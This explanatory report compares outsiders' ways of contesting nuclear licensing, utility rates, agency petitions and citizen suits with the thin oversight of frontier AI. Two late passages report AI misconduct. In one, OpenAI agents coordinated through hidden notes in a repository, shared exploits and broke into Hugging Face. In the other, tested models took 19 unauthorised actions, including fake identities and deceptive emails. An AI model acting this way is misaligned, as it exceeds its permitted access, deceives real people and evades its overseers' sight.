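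The outsiders gained information, forced some answers, and turned a request for quiet approval into a case with evidence and a judge. They had less effect on the result, partly because the company's proposal was already meant to protect other customers. Michigan is also unusual in funding both public advocates and intervenors, by dividing money it collects from utilities between the attorney general and nonprofit groups.

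In Wisconsin, We Energies applied for a data centre tariff in March 2025. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin (2026) approved a modified version in April 2026. It removed an option that would have let very large customers pay for only part of the service, and it required them to cover 100% of their costs. In *State Regulators Make Substantial Modifications to We Energies’ AI Data Center Tariff* (2026), Clean Wisconsin credits itself and other intervenors with the changes. Defeating the application outright would not have helped other customers, because the data centres would then have received power without special conditions.

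Some advocates negotiate instead. In September 2026 Pacific Power agreed to charge data centres in Oregon directly for the new equipment they need. It had negotiated for months with the commission's staff, the state's Citizens' Utility Board, and environmental and community groups (The Corvallis Advocate's *Pacific Power and State Regulators Near Deal* (2026)). The board called the agreement the strongest yet from a for-profit electric utility.

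A permanent office is especially useful when time is short. Utah gives its commission 60 days to rule on a contract between a utility and a very large customer. In one case, the Utah Public Service Commission (2026) set the schedule on 13 February, and the state's Office of Consumer Services filed testimony 18 days later, on 3 March. An association of energy users also met that date, but a week later it was still asking to see documents marked for regulators only. A tenants' group that had to find a lawyer first would probably have missed the case.

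### Price, not safety

Consumer advocates mostly argue about money. If the fishing club wanted a $100 million cooling tower on the reactor upstream, the state's advocate might well oppose it, because customers would pay for the tower and most of them do not fish. An advocate might also object to a safety improvement that seemed too expensive for the risk it removed. The evidence on allowed returns does not show that these offices make power stations safer.

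Public advocates have affected nuclear power through its price. Holburn and Vanden Bergh cite a 1989 study by Glenn Woroch of cases in which commissions refused to let utilities charge customers for part of a reactor's cost. The amounts refused tended to be larger when advocates were heavily involved. The risk of a refusal gives a company a reason to build carefully, but also to economise or not build at all.

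No federal office of the same kind has lasted. Congress rejected a general consumer advocacy agency in the 1970s despite President Carter's strong support, and the few specialised ones it created were short-lived. Stein (2012), in *Perilous Proxies*, argues that independence from politicians makes state advocates more effective but seems to have hurt the federal ones, which lost touch with the consumers they represented. Jacobs (2024) concludes more generally from energy regulation that modest efforts to widen participation can succeed, while more ambitious ones generally falter.

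A legislature can also abolish a public advocate's office that it created. Georgia lost its office in the 2008 budget cuts, according to state senators cited by RMI, an energy research group, although Fremeth and his colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no state that had dismantled its office. A bill to restore Georgia's office failed in the 2025–26 session, while the state was attracting many data centres. However, Georgia's voters elect their utility commissioners, and they have since given Democrats a majority on the commission. Law360's *Ga. Utility Board Likely To Tighten Rules For Data Centers* reports that experts think this could bring tougher rules for big power users, though probably not soon.

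## Whether outsiders can start a case themselves: petitions and citizen suits

Intervenors and commenters have to wait for a company to apply for a licence or an agency to propose a rule, just as a state's consumer advocate can fight a rate increase only after a utility asks for one. If a reactor has had its licence for years and no agency is changing the rules, a fishing club that objects to it has no proceeding to join.

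Petitions and citizen suits let outsiders start a case themselves. A citizen petition is a formal request that an agency make, change or enforce a rule. In a citizen suit, private people sue a company that is breaking the law or an agency that has failed to do something a statute requires.

### Asking for a rule and asking for enforcement

The Administrative Procedure Act gives any "interested person" the right to petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, and a letter is enough. The agency must deal with the petition within a reasonable time, and if it refuses, it must promptly give a brief explanation. In practice, an answer can take years. In 2007 two environmental groups asked the EPA to ban the insecticide chlorpyrifos. In 2015 a federal appeals court called the delay "egregious" and ordered the agency to answer.

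How a court treats a refusal depends on what the petitioner asked for. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners in Texas and Oklahoma had petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop the states from using certain drugs for executions, because the agency had never approved the drugs for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Court thought an agency, with its limited staff, was better placed than a judge to decide which violations to pursue. Congress can overcome the presumption by telling the agency when it must act.

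The Court left open whether this also applied to refusals to write a rule. Lower courts decided that they could review such refusals, because they are less common than refusals to enforce and more often depend on a question of law, but that they should rarely overturn them. The fishing club can therefore challenge an agency's refusal to set a stricter limit on warm water from every power station, though it would probably lose. It normally can't challenge a refusal to enforce the existing limit against the plant upstream.

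### Massachusetts v. EPA

The most successful rulemaking petition took more than ten years. In October 1999 the International Center for Technology Assessment, a small nonprofit in Washington, and 18 other organisations asked the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that it judges to contribute to pollution likely to endanger health or welfare.

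The EPA took comments in 2001 and received about 50,000. In September 2003 it refused the petition. It said the Act gave it no power over greenhouse gases, and that using such a power would be unwise anyway, partly because the president preferred voluntary programmes and might want to bargain with other countries. Massachusetts, 11 other states, and several cities and environmental groups challenged the refusal in court, and lost in the D.C. Circuit in 2005.

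In April 2007 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. It let Massachusetts sue because the rising sea threatened land the state owned. It held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act, and that the Act did not let the EPA refuse a petition for reasons unrelated to whether the pollution is dangerous. The Court did not order the EPA to regulate cars. The agency could find a danger, find none, or explain why it could not tell.

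In December 2007 EPA staff emailed the White House a draft finding of danger, but White House officials declined to open the email. The agency made no finding before President Bush left office. Under President Obama, it issued one in December 2009 and set standards for cars of model years 2012 to 2016 in May 2010. It issued rules for trucks in 2011 and for power stations in 2015.

The petition forced the EPA to respond, and the lawsuit made some responses illegal, but the rules came only after a president who wanted them took office. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the 2009 finding and its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, relying mainly on a reading of the Act close to the one the Court had rejected in 2007. Health and environmental groups sued within days.

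### Three agencies, three kinds of petition

Agencies and Congress have added special kinds of petition to the general right. They differ mostly in what happens after the agency refuses.

| Petition | Deadline for an answer | What a court can do about a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| For a rule, under the Administrative Procedure Act | A reasonable time | Check the agency's reasons, very deferentially |
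| To the NRC, for action against a licence holder | A reasonable time | Normally nothing |
| To the FDA | 180 days, though the answer may be that it needs longer | Check the agency's reasons |
| To the EPA about a chemical, under the Toxic Substances Control Act | 90 days | Hold a new trial |

Section 2.206 of the NRC's regulations allows anyone to ask the agency to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The petitioner need not live near the plant or file a contention. A senior official decides, and the petitioner has no right to appeal to the commissioners. The courts have treated refusals as unreviewable under *Heckler*.

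The NRC's inspector general reported in 2017 that the agency had issued no orders in response to the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. In 2016 seven of the NRC's own engineers, acting as private citizens, filed a petition about an electrical weakness that affected nearly every American plant. They got no order either, although the industry was already working on a voluntary fix. A count of orders leaves out repairs that plant owners make without one.

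At Byron, the League of Women Voters of Rockford tried both a petition and a hearing. It petitioned the NRC to halt construction of the plant, the NRC refused, and in 1982 an appeals court upheld the refusal. The hearing board had to rule on the evidence from the league and other intervenors, and two years later they persuaded it to refuse the operating licence. That refusal lasted nine months.

Drug companies also use petitions against competitors. A company whose patent is about to expire can ask the FDA to require more tests before it approves cheaper generic copies. *Citizen Petitions: An Empirical Study* (2012), by the law professor Michael Carrier and Daryl Wander, examined petitions from 2001 to 2010. Brand-name drug makers had filed 68% of those studied, and the FDA denied 81% of the ones that challenged generics. A later study by Carrier covered 2011 to 2015 and included only petitions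 that could delay a generic. Brand-name companies filed 92% of them, and the FDA denied 92%.

A petition can be worth filing even if it will almost certainly fail. Suppose a drug earns $1 billion a year and would lose 80% of that to generics. Each month without competition is then worth about $67 million to its maker, so a 5% chance of a single month's delay is worth $3.3 million, far more than the lawyers would charge. Congress responded in 2007 by telling the FDA not to delay a generic because of a petition unless public health required it. It also told the FDA to answer such petitions within 180 days, a limit it later cut to 150.

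Ordinary petitioners sometimes succeed at the FDA. In 2009 Fred Kummerow, a 94-year-old scientist who had studied trans fats for decades, asked the agency to ban them from food. After four years without a reply, he sued. In 2015 the FDA decided the oils containing most of these fats were no longer generally recognised as safe. Other groups had been pressing for the same thing, so his petition deserves only part of the credit.

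### A new trial over fluoride

Section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act gives petitioners much more power. If the EPA denies a petition to regulate a chemical, or does not answer within 90 days, the petitioner can ask a federal district court to decide the question afresh. The judge hears witnesses and does not have to defer to the agency. If the petitioner shows that the chemical probably poses an unreasonable risk, the court orders the EPA to start making a rule.

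In 2016 Food & Water Watch, the Fluoride Action Network and others asked the EPA to ban adding fluoride to drinking water, which many American towns do to prevent tooth decay. The agency refused, and the groups sued. Judge Edward Chen held a first trial in 2020. He then paused the case to wait for a review of the science by the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, and held a second trial in 2024.

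That September he ruled for the petitioners. One of his calculations started from 4 milligrams per litre, a concentration at which he found good evidence that fluoride lowers children's IQ. Dividing that by ten, a usual margin of safety, gives 0.4 milligrams, which is below the 0.7 recommended for American tap water. He found that the margin was too small, though not that 0.7 milligrams certainly harms anyone. He ordered the EPA to deal with the risk but let it choose how.

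The EPA appealed, and continued the appeal under President Trump, whose health secretary opposes fluoridation. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the agency raised legal objections and did not ask the appeals court to reconsider the science. On 21 May, three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the order in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). They held that Chen had taken over the case. Both sides had agreed not to use the unfinished federal review at the first trial, and both later asked him to decide on the evidence from that trial, but he insisted on seeing the review. He must now rule again using only the first trial's evidence.

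The decision is important but narrow, according to a note by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, because the judges did not decide whether fluoridation is an unreasonable risk. The American Dental Association, which supports fluoridation, applauded the decision (ADA News). The judges also did not decide whether petitioners in other cases may introduce evidence that was not in their original petition. They allowed it here because both sides had introduced new evidence. If a later court bars such evidence, a group will need to have its whole scientific case ready before it petitions the EPA, and the new trial will be much less useful to it.

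The petitioners may still lose on standing. Mondaq's *Trump EPA Seeks Reversal of Ruling* explains the agency's argument, which Chen must also consider, that the only relevant witness has water that naturally contains fluoride, so a ban on adding it would not help. In August 2026, Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to extend the deadline for seeking review to 19 October. The groups were also waiting for the Ninth Circuit to clarify what new evidence on standing they could offer. Ten years after the petition, the EPA is under no order to act on fluoride.

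### How a citizen suit works

Congress put the first modern citizen-suit provision in section 304 of the Clean Air Act in 1970 and a similar one in section 505 of the Clean Water Act in 1972. The Atomic Energy Act has no such provision, so the fishing club could not sue the plant upstream for breaking a safety condition in its NRC licence. But a plant that discharges warm water also needs a permit under the Clean Water Act, which might set a temperature limit of 32°C.

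1. The club looks for a violation. Permit holders must measure their own discharges and report them, and the reports are public. The club finds that the water exceeded 32°C on 40 days last summer. The company can hardly dispute its own figures.

2. The club writes to the company, the state and the EPA, describing the violations, and then waits 60 days. In that time the company can fix the problem or the government can take over. (Clean Air Act suits over a missing construction permit do not require this notice.)

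3. If the state or the EPA has already taken the company to court and is "diligently prosecuting" the case, the club can't bring its own, though it can usually join theirs. Under the Clean Water Act, some penalty proceedings inside an agency also block a suit for penalties.

4. Otherwise the club sues, with a member who fishes there to give it standing, and sends copies of the complaint to the EPA and the Attorney General. The federal government may join the case at any time.

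5. If the club wins, the judge can order the company to comply and to pay a penalty. The current maximum under the Clean Water Act is $68,445 a day for each violation, or about $2.7 million for 40 days. The money goes to the US Treasury, and the club gets none of it.

6. The judge can order the company to pay the club's lawyers and expert witnesses. This is called fee-shifting, and without it few groups could afford to sue. If the club loses, it normally pays only its own costs.

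People can also sue the EPA for missing a deadline that Congress set. The Government Accountability Office found that nine of the 32 major rules the EPA issued between mid-2008 and mid-2013 followed settlements of such suits. The settlements set dates for the rules but left their content to the EPA. People can't bring this kind of suit when the statute allows the agency to act but doesn't require it to.

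### Gwaltney and violations in the past

The Supreme Court limited citizen suits in *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987). Gwaltney, a Virginia meat packer, repeatedly violated its discharge permit between 1981 and 1984, and two environmental groups sued a few weeks after the last recorded violation. The Court held that because the Clean Water Act allows suits against someone who is "in violation", in the present tense, the groups could not sue over violations that were wholly in the past. They could sue if they alleged in good faith that the violations were continuing or likely to recur.

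The Court also worried that citizen suits could undermine deals between regulators and companies. It wrote that these suits are meant "to supplement rather than to supplant" government action. Suppose the EPA agrees not to seek penalties if a company installs better equipment than the law requires. If a citizen could sue for those same penalties a year later, companies would have little reason to make such a deal.

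If the plant fixes its cooling system in October and the 60 days end in November, the fishing club probably has no case, no matter how many fish died in July. The club's letter may have caused the repair, but there would be no court record of that. Congress loosened this rule for air pollution in 1990, so people can now sue under the Clean Air Act over past violations if there is evidence that they were repeated.

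### Who sues, and whether it reduces pollution

Private groups probably bring at most a few hundred citizen suits against polluters each year, while hundreds of thousands of sites hold water permits. Most are under the Clean Water Act, because companies' own reports make violations easy to prove. Air pollution is usually harder to measure and trace.

David Adelman and Jori Reilly-Diakun found in *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top* (2021) that citizen suits were concentrated in places with strong environmental groups and sympathetic politics. The suits are supposed to help most where regulators do least, but those places often have nobody with the money and lawyers to bring them.

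*Private Citizen Suits and Public Enforcement* (2010), by the economists Christian Langpap and Jay Shimshack, found that private suits partly replace government enforcement of the Clean Water Act and partly add to it. Where private enforcement increased, governments inspected less but punished more. A regulator that receives a 60-day notice may feel obliged to act on a violation it already knew about, and may then send its inspectors elsewhere. The effect on water quality is harder to estimate, because groups choose to sue where the violations are bad.

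Citizen suits can lead to large penalties, but they can take years. Environmental groups sued ExxonMobil in 2010 over illegal air pollution from its complex at Baytown, Texas. In December 2024 the full Fifth Circuit left in place a penalty of $14.25 million. ExxonMobil can easily afford that, but the prospect of paying both sides' lawyers for 14 years may deter it more.

The best-known critic is the legal scholar Michael Greve. The Justice Department cites his 1990 article on private enforcement in its brief against the suit over xAI's turbines. Greve thought fee-shifting and settlements had turned the suits into a subsidy for environmental groups. A company facing a $2.7 million penalty may prefer to pay $300,000 to a river restoration project plus the legal fees of the group that sued, and the project may belong to that group's friends. Greve also complained that groups sued private companies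 but mostly did not sue city sewage works, which often had worse records. A group paid by results will look for violations that are easy to prove, and these may not be the most harmful ones.

These are fair points, but the statutes already limit the profit. A group collects fees only if it achieves something, and the government can object before a judge approves a settlement. Regulators also have skewed priorities, since a state may be reluctant to fine its own cities or a large employer. The Sabin Center's *The End of Citizen Suits for Environmental Protection?* cites Sarah Morath, a law professor at Wake Forest University, who considers the suits an effective part of environmental clean-up. If governments prosecuted every serious violation, the "diligently prosecuting" bar would leave private groups very few cases to bring.

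### The gas turbines near Memphis

A major citizen suit of 2026 tests whether the government can stop such a suit without prosecuting anyone. It concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers to get power quickly to its data centres around Memphis, Tennessee.

The first dispute was over the Colossus site in Memphis itself. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the Southern Environmental Law Center's claim that xAI ran at least 35 turbines there without permits. In June 2025 the center sent xAI a 60-day notice on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. About two weeks later the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines, but the application was already pending, so the notice may have had little effect on the decision.

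xAI then built a power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply a second data centre, Colossus 2. The NAACP's complaint counts at least 27 turbines there, with a total capacity of at least 495 megawatts, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. It estimates that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, a main ingredient of smog.

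Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permits. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The plaintiffs reply that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is 100 feet long (Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*). The fishing club's case would be simpler because the plant in that case has a permit with a numerical limit, while the NAACP first has to persuade a judge that the state misread its own rules.

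The NAACP sued on 14 April 2026. It asked for pollution controls, an order stopping the turbines until xAI has permits, and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. At that rate, one violation lasting 200 days could cost nearly $25 million, though judges seldom impose the maximum. On 6 May it asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case goes on.

On 15 June the federal government intervened, and asked the court to dismiss the case. It had never before done this in a citizen suit against a private company, according to Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*. The Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) makes two main arguments:

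- The Clean Air Act lets the government join any citizen suit "as a matter of right". A party that joins as a plaintiff can also dismiss the case, and Congress meant the government to have the last word on enforcement.
- The Constitution gives the president the power to enforce federal law. Penalties go to the Treasury, so the NAACP is really enforcing the law for the government, which does not want it to.

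The government relied on *Heckler* and *Gwaltney* to argue that officials may choose not to enforce the law. But *Heckler* stops people from suing an agency for doing nothing, and the NAACP is suing the polluter. In *Gwaltney*, the Court was interpreting a statute that let citizens sue over continuing violations, and the NAACP says xAI's violations are continuing. The Clean Air Act also has no clause like the one in the False Claims Act that expressly lets the government dismiss fraud suits private people bring on its behalf.

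The department also argued that stopping the turbines would endanger national security. A Pentagon official declared that xAI's Grok model had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during a recent operation. Mississippi's governor wrote that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy.

On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government may join the case but can't end it, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026). Congress had specified that officials can block a citizen suit by bringing and diligently pursuing their own case, and the EPA has brought none against xAI. Brown considered the national security argument irrelevant to whether the government could end the suit. Four days later, the government filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit, asking her to declare that the case cannot continue over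 its objection.

On 30 October the judge refused xAI's own request to dismiss the suit. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air plan and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind her. She also rejected the constitutional argument, because people who bring citizen suits act in their own name, over harm to themselves. Her ruling makes the government's new claim unlikely to succeed before her.

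The Fifth Circuit, which would hear an appeal, may be more receptive. In the summer it refused to pause the case, but one of its judges, dissenting in the ExxonMobil case, wrote that citizen suits need the consent of the authorities. If that view prevailed, companies the government favours would have little to fear from citizen suits. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* warns that the argument could extend beyond the Clean Air Act. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), from lawyers for the NAACP, calls the suits a backstop for when regulators fail to act, but they would be of little use for that if the same regulators could block them.

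Brown has not yet found that xAI broke the law, and in late October, nearly six months after the NAACP requested an injunction, she still had not decided whether to grant one. If she does, xAI may have to run Colossus 2 on less power for a while, which could slow its work on new models. But the Clean Air Act covers only the turbines' emissions. Once xAI has its permits and pollution controls, it can train any model at the site, and neither the NAACP nor the judge could use this case to ask whether the model is safe.

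## What critics of frontier AI lack without a licensing forum

The suit over xAI's turbines can't address whether a model is safe, and no American agency holds public hearings on that question. A company can train and release frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, without a licence. Since mid-2026, federal officials have reviewed some of these models before release and have had a say in who may use them, but outsiders have no part in those reviews.

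### The secret framework

President Trump started the reviews on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order told several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose.

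The federal government had tested models before this. A Commerce Department centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (Digital Policy Alert).

In early August the leading companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a framework for the new reviews. The administration decided not to publish the framework, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as covering closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. Companies submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review they keep it in a secure environment, log who uses it, and limit their own employees' access.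 Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be exempt.

A coalition from the left and right asked the White House to release its framework for testing AI models, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It had still not been released in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer, starting with which models the framework covers.

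Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published threshold for hacking ability could help a developer train a model to score just below it. But reactor licensing cases involve secrets too, and the NRC has procedures for showing sensitive and even classified documents to parties who have the right clearance and a need to see them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It recommends independent assessors from federally funded research centres and public criteria for trusted partners. These changes would probably improve the tests, but they would not let a critic of a particular model into the review, because the assessors already work for the Defense Department and cleared officials would still make the final decision.

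### Whether the review amounts to approval

The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Yet officials were already restricting models before the framework existed. In June a government directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Limited access to Mythos 5 resumed after the Commerce Secretary wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

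The same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (Miami Herald) and that this was not the company's "preferred long term model" (KEYT). Executive Order 14409 gives both offices only a consulting role, which may be why companies were unsure who was in charge.

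By July the government was also deciding who got early access to later models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, argues that choosing the partners still lets the government control distribution. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, also called it a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan).

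The critics are right about June, because a company that needs the government's agreement for each customer needs its approval, whatever the order calls it. It is harder to know how the reviews have worked since August, because neither the framework nor its results are public. The approval also seems to cover the first weeks a model is on sale and mainly one danger, hacking, whereas a reactor licence covers the whole plant for 40 years.

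The public has no way to take part in this review, and the official denial that it is a licensing requirement has legal consequences. Reactor opponents' rights to a hearing, an impact statement and an appeal all depend on a decision the government acknowledges making. When a company agrees to an official's request, an outsider may have no such decision to challenge. The order itself creates no rights enforceable against the government. A customer left off the list of partners could at least show an injury. But someone who thinks the reviewers passed a dangerous model would have the same trouble with standing as Tamlyn Hunt had in Hawaii, and might not know that a review had taken place.

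### The SI Force and its auditors

On 29 September the White House announced an accord with the leading AI companies. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means no court can enforce it.

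The Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. One of its vice chairs is building a system through which companies will warn the government about breaches and other incidents. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

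On 3 December the task force met six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December. By the end of January they are to have minimum standards for internal controls. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, said they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance.

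The SI Force did not order any of this. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. An auditor may well see documents that no intervenor would get, but the company hires the auditor, and a critic with a specific worry has no right to have the auditor look into it.

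### State and European law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives outsiders more than the federal arrangements do. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, but it has no duty to answer them, and the companies' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

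Much depends on how officials use the law. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but shortens the usual deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. Illinois passed its own frontier AI law in 2026. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish information and report incidents, but unlike reactor licensing, they don't require a developer to persuade a regulator before it releases a model.

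The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict them or withdraw them from the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build products on a model can file a formal complaint with the Commission's AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can send the office an alert. Other people can complain to national authorities, which do not supervise the models themselves. Campaigners can also lobby the Commission, but there is no hearing for them to join.

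### A reactor applicant and an AI developer

| What critics can use | Reactor applicant | AI developer in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | A Federal Register notice, with up to 60 days to request a hearing | None before a federal review |
| Access to the application | Most of it is online | There is no public application, but state law requires a framework and a report on each model |
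| Sworn evidence | Witnesses testify on admitted contentions | Only in a lawsuit or before a legislature |
| Duty to answer | A board must rule on each admitted contention | None towards the public |
| Power to delay | Some, though the NRC now aims to finish within 262 days | Almost none over a model, some over a data centre |
| Appeal to a court | Yes, for admitted parties | No licence to appeal against, though people can bring other suits |
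| Funded opponents | No federal money | No federal money |

Critics of AI lose no intervenor funding (the last row) by lacking a licensing forum, because Congress banned the NRC from paying intervenors. They may even be better off, since wealthy donors support several organisations that employ people able to test a model, while the fishing club had to find a hydrologist.

### Documents, incidents and sworn answers

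A reactor application gave critics a fixed document to challenge. A critic could write, for example, that section 2.4 had left out the flood of 1936, and the company could not quietly avoid the objection. The nearest equivalent for AI is the system card, a report in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Some run to more than 100 pages. But system cards usually come out on the day of release, so by the time a critic finds a mistake, people are already using the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card only weeks later, after complaints. SB 53 now requires a report by the time of release, but a company can remove trade secrets and security details if it describes what it took out and why.

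Outsiders can learn from incident reports what went wrong, though often late and in the company's own words. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two OpenAI researchers explained at a security conference in August how it had started (Nolan). Agents testing an unreleased model in early May had struggled with their tasks and begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. The researchers' account was candid and probably more useful than many regulatory filings. At a contested hearing, however, an intervenor could have suggested questions for the licensing board to ask, such as who at OpenAI had seen the notes and when.

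Britain's AI Security Institute has been another good source. It disclosed that two American models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests in July, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models had created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. Americans learned this from the British government's tests, while the US government's tests were classified.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said after the escapes that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents.

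Whistleblowers can reveal information that no company would choose to publish. SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a danger to the authorities, but an engineer in another department who notices the same danger gets less protection. The person who knows about a fault may not be the one assigned to look for it, as with the welds at Byron.

Sworn evidence mostly comes from lawsuits, and what they cover depends on who can afford to sue. In 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's suit against the company about a 52-page memo he had written to directors on Altman's conduct. Musk owned a competing developer, and his lawyers had no duty to ask what a safety researcher would have asked.

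### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest thing to an intervenor in frontier AI is an outside evaluator that a company has agreed to let in. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, have access much like an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

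OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In some ways this access is better than anything the fishing club could get. METR doesn't have to find a flaw before it gets the evidence, as a petitioner to the NRC does. A reactor company has to give an intervenor only the documents relevant to the intervenor's admitted contentions, whereas six people working inside a company can learn, before release, things they didn't know to ask about.

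Evaluators are in a weak position because they depend on the company's consent. Comparing them to bank examiners overstates their power, since a bank can't refuse its examiners and their agency can order it to change. An evaluator can only publish and hope that somebody acts. An evaluator who wants access to the next model also has some reason to soften its criticism of this one, though METR's reputation depends on not softening it too much. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a company claims that a finding the evaluator considers essential is confidential. A licensing board would rule on that kind of dispute, but without one, the contract gives the company the stronger position.

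### Comments and attorneys general

An agency that proposes a rule must answer significant comments, but most federal requests for comment on AI have not been about rules. In 2025 the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 comments. It published them and released the plan that July. No court could review whether officials had considered an important objection, because a request for ideas does not lead to a binding rule. In September 2024 the Commerce Department did propose a rule, which would have made developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025, before the department had finalized it.

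State attorneys general have been more useful to critics, because they can demand documents and go to court without showing a personal injury. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Former employees, academics and charities urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The critics had no right to a hearing, and OpenAI restructured that October on terms many of them disliked. Even so, they changed OpenAI's plan more than most intervenors changed a reactor's design.

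### Data-centre permits as a substitute target

Although a frontier model doesn't need a permit, the data centre that runs it needs several. If a developer planned a data centre instead of a reactor upstream of the fishing club, the club could speak at a zoning meeting, comment on the permit to discharge warm water, and sue if one of its members fishes there. People can also raise objections in the rate cases over data centres' electricity. These are the only procedures in which opponents of AI can regularly delay something an AI company wants.

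Opponents of data centres have had some success. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing a large data-centre site, which would have given the site access to city water. That October Microsoft dropped a planned site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected.

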